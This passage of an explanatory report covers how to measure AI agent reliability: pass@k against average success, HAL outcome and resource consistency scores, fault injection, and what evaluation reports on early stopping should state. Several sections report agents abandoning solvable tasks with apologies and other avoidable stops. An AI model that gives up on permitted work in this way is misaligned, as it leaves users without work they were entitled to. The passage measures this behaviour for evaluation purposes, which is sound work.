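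Comparing the average success rate with pass@k can also show what further training has changed. Milletarì and Kundu compared versions of Qwen-3.8-27b with and without reinforcement learning. The training raised the average success rate by 4 to 15 points in five business settings, but pass@5 and pass@20 hardly changed. This suggests the model became more consistent on tasks it could already solve. Training that removed avoidable stops could have the same effect.

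### What the HAL results show about consistency

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) at Princeton University measures reliability separately from accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times each on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They measure a task's outcome consistency as $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all five runs have the same outcome, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two differ. An agent that gives up every time also scores 1, so readers need the success rate to interpret the score.

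They also measure how much the agent's use of resources varies:

$$C_{\text{res}} = \exp(-\text{CV}), \qquad \text{CV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}},$$

with CV averaged over resources such as time, cost and calls. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls in each of four runs and stops after 3 in the fifth. Counting calls alone, its resource consistency is about 0.66. If it made 80 calls in the fifth run instead, the figure would be 0.47. Low resource consistency can therefore come from early stops, from over-persistence or from both.

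Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run. Their use of tokens and computing also varied widely, especially on the general-assistant tasks. On the harder of those tasks, Gemini and many Claude models took more actions, and for most models the cost became less predictable. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

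Most models handled tool faults well in Rabanser and colleagues' study, which seems to conflict with the large drops in the fault-injection benchmarks. One likely reason is that they injected faults with a probability of only 20%, while about 40% of calls went wrong in Bench2Robust's main tests. They also used only one harness for each benchmark, so the results might differ with another harness.

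### Two purposes that need different scores

Someone who wants to know what a model could do should remove avoidable stops. In the example, that means reporting 61% rather than 49%, and perhaps allowing several attempts. Hints should count when assessing the risk of misuse, because a person trying to misuse the model could supply them, but not when assessing what the agent could do unsupervised.

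An evaluator who wants to know how a product will behave should include stopped runs in the score, because users will encounter them. The relevant score is 49%, or 62% if the product automatically sends "Continue." after every run. Crashes also count if they would happen in the product, although the evaluator should exclude them when looking for the cause of a stop. Tests with a different harness, or with an extra instruction to persist, would measure a different product.

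How reliable an agent must be also depends on whether a person checks its work. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* argues that a moderately reliable coding assistant can be useful because a person reviews its output, but that 90% success with unpredictable failures is unacceptable when the agent works alone. For agents that work alone, pass^k is the better measure.

### What an evaluation report should state

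*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting repeated runs, recurring failures, the rate of successful recovery and how complete each run's record is. A report on early stopping also needs the details in the table, which again uses invented figures for the 100-run example.

| What to state | In the example |
|---|---|
| Why each run ended | 49 correct answers, 13 wrong answers, 8 runs out of budget and 30 apologies; 6 crashed runs repeated |
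| Calls and budget used | A median of 9 calls before an apology, with a limit of 60 |
| Exact continuation text | "Continue." sent once, as a user message |
| Scores without and with continuation | 49% and 61%; 62% if every run receives the message |
| Share of stops recovered | 12 of 30, with a 95% interval of 25% to 58% |
| Wrong stops on solvable tasks | 30 of 100 |
| Failures to stop on impossible tasks | 9 of 50 from the start; 8 of 30 impossible copies after "Continue." |

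The report should give both the wording and the position of the continuation message, because either can change the result.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also advises setting minimum acceptable results before the test and keeping the measures separate. Suppose a new prompt cuts wrong stops from 30% to 10% but raises failures to stop on impossible tasks from 18% to 38%. The average of the two error rates stays at 24%, but the new version would be much riskier to leave unsupervised with a company's payments.
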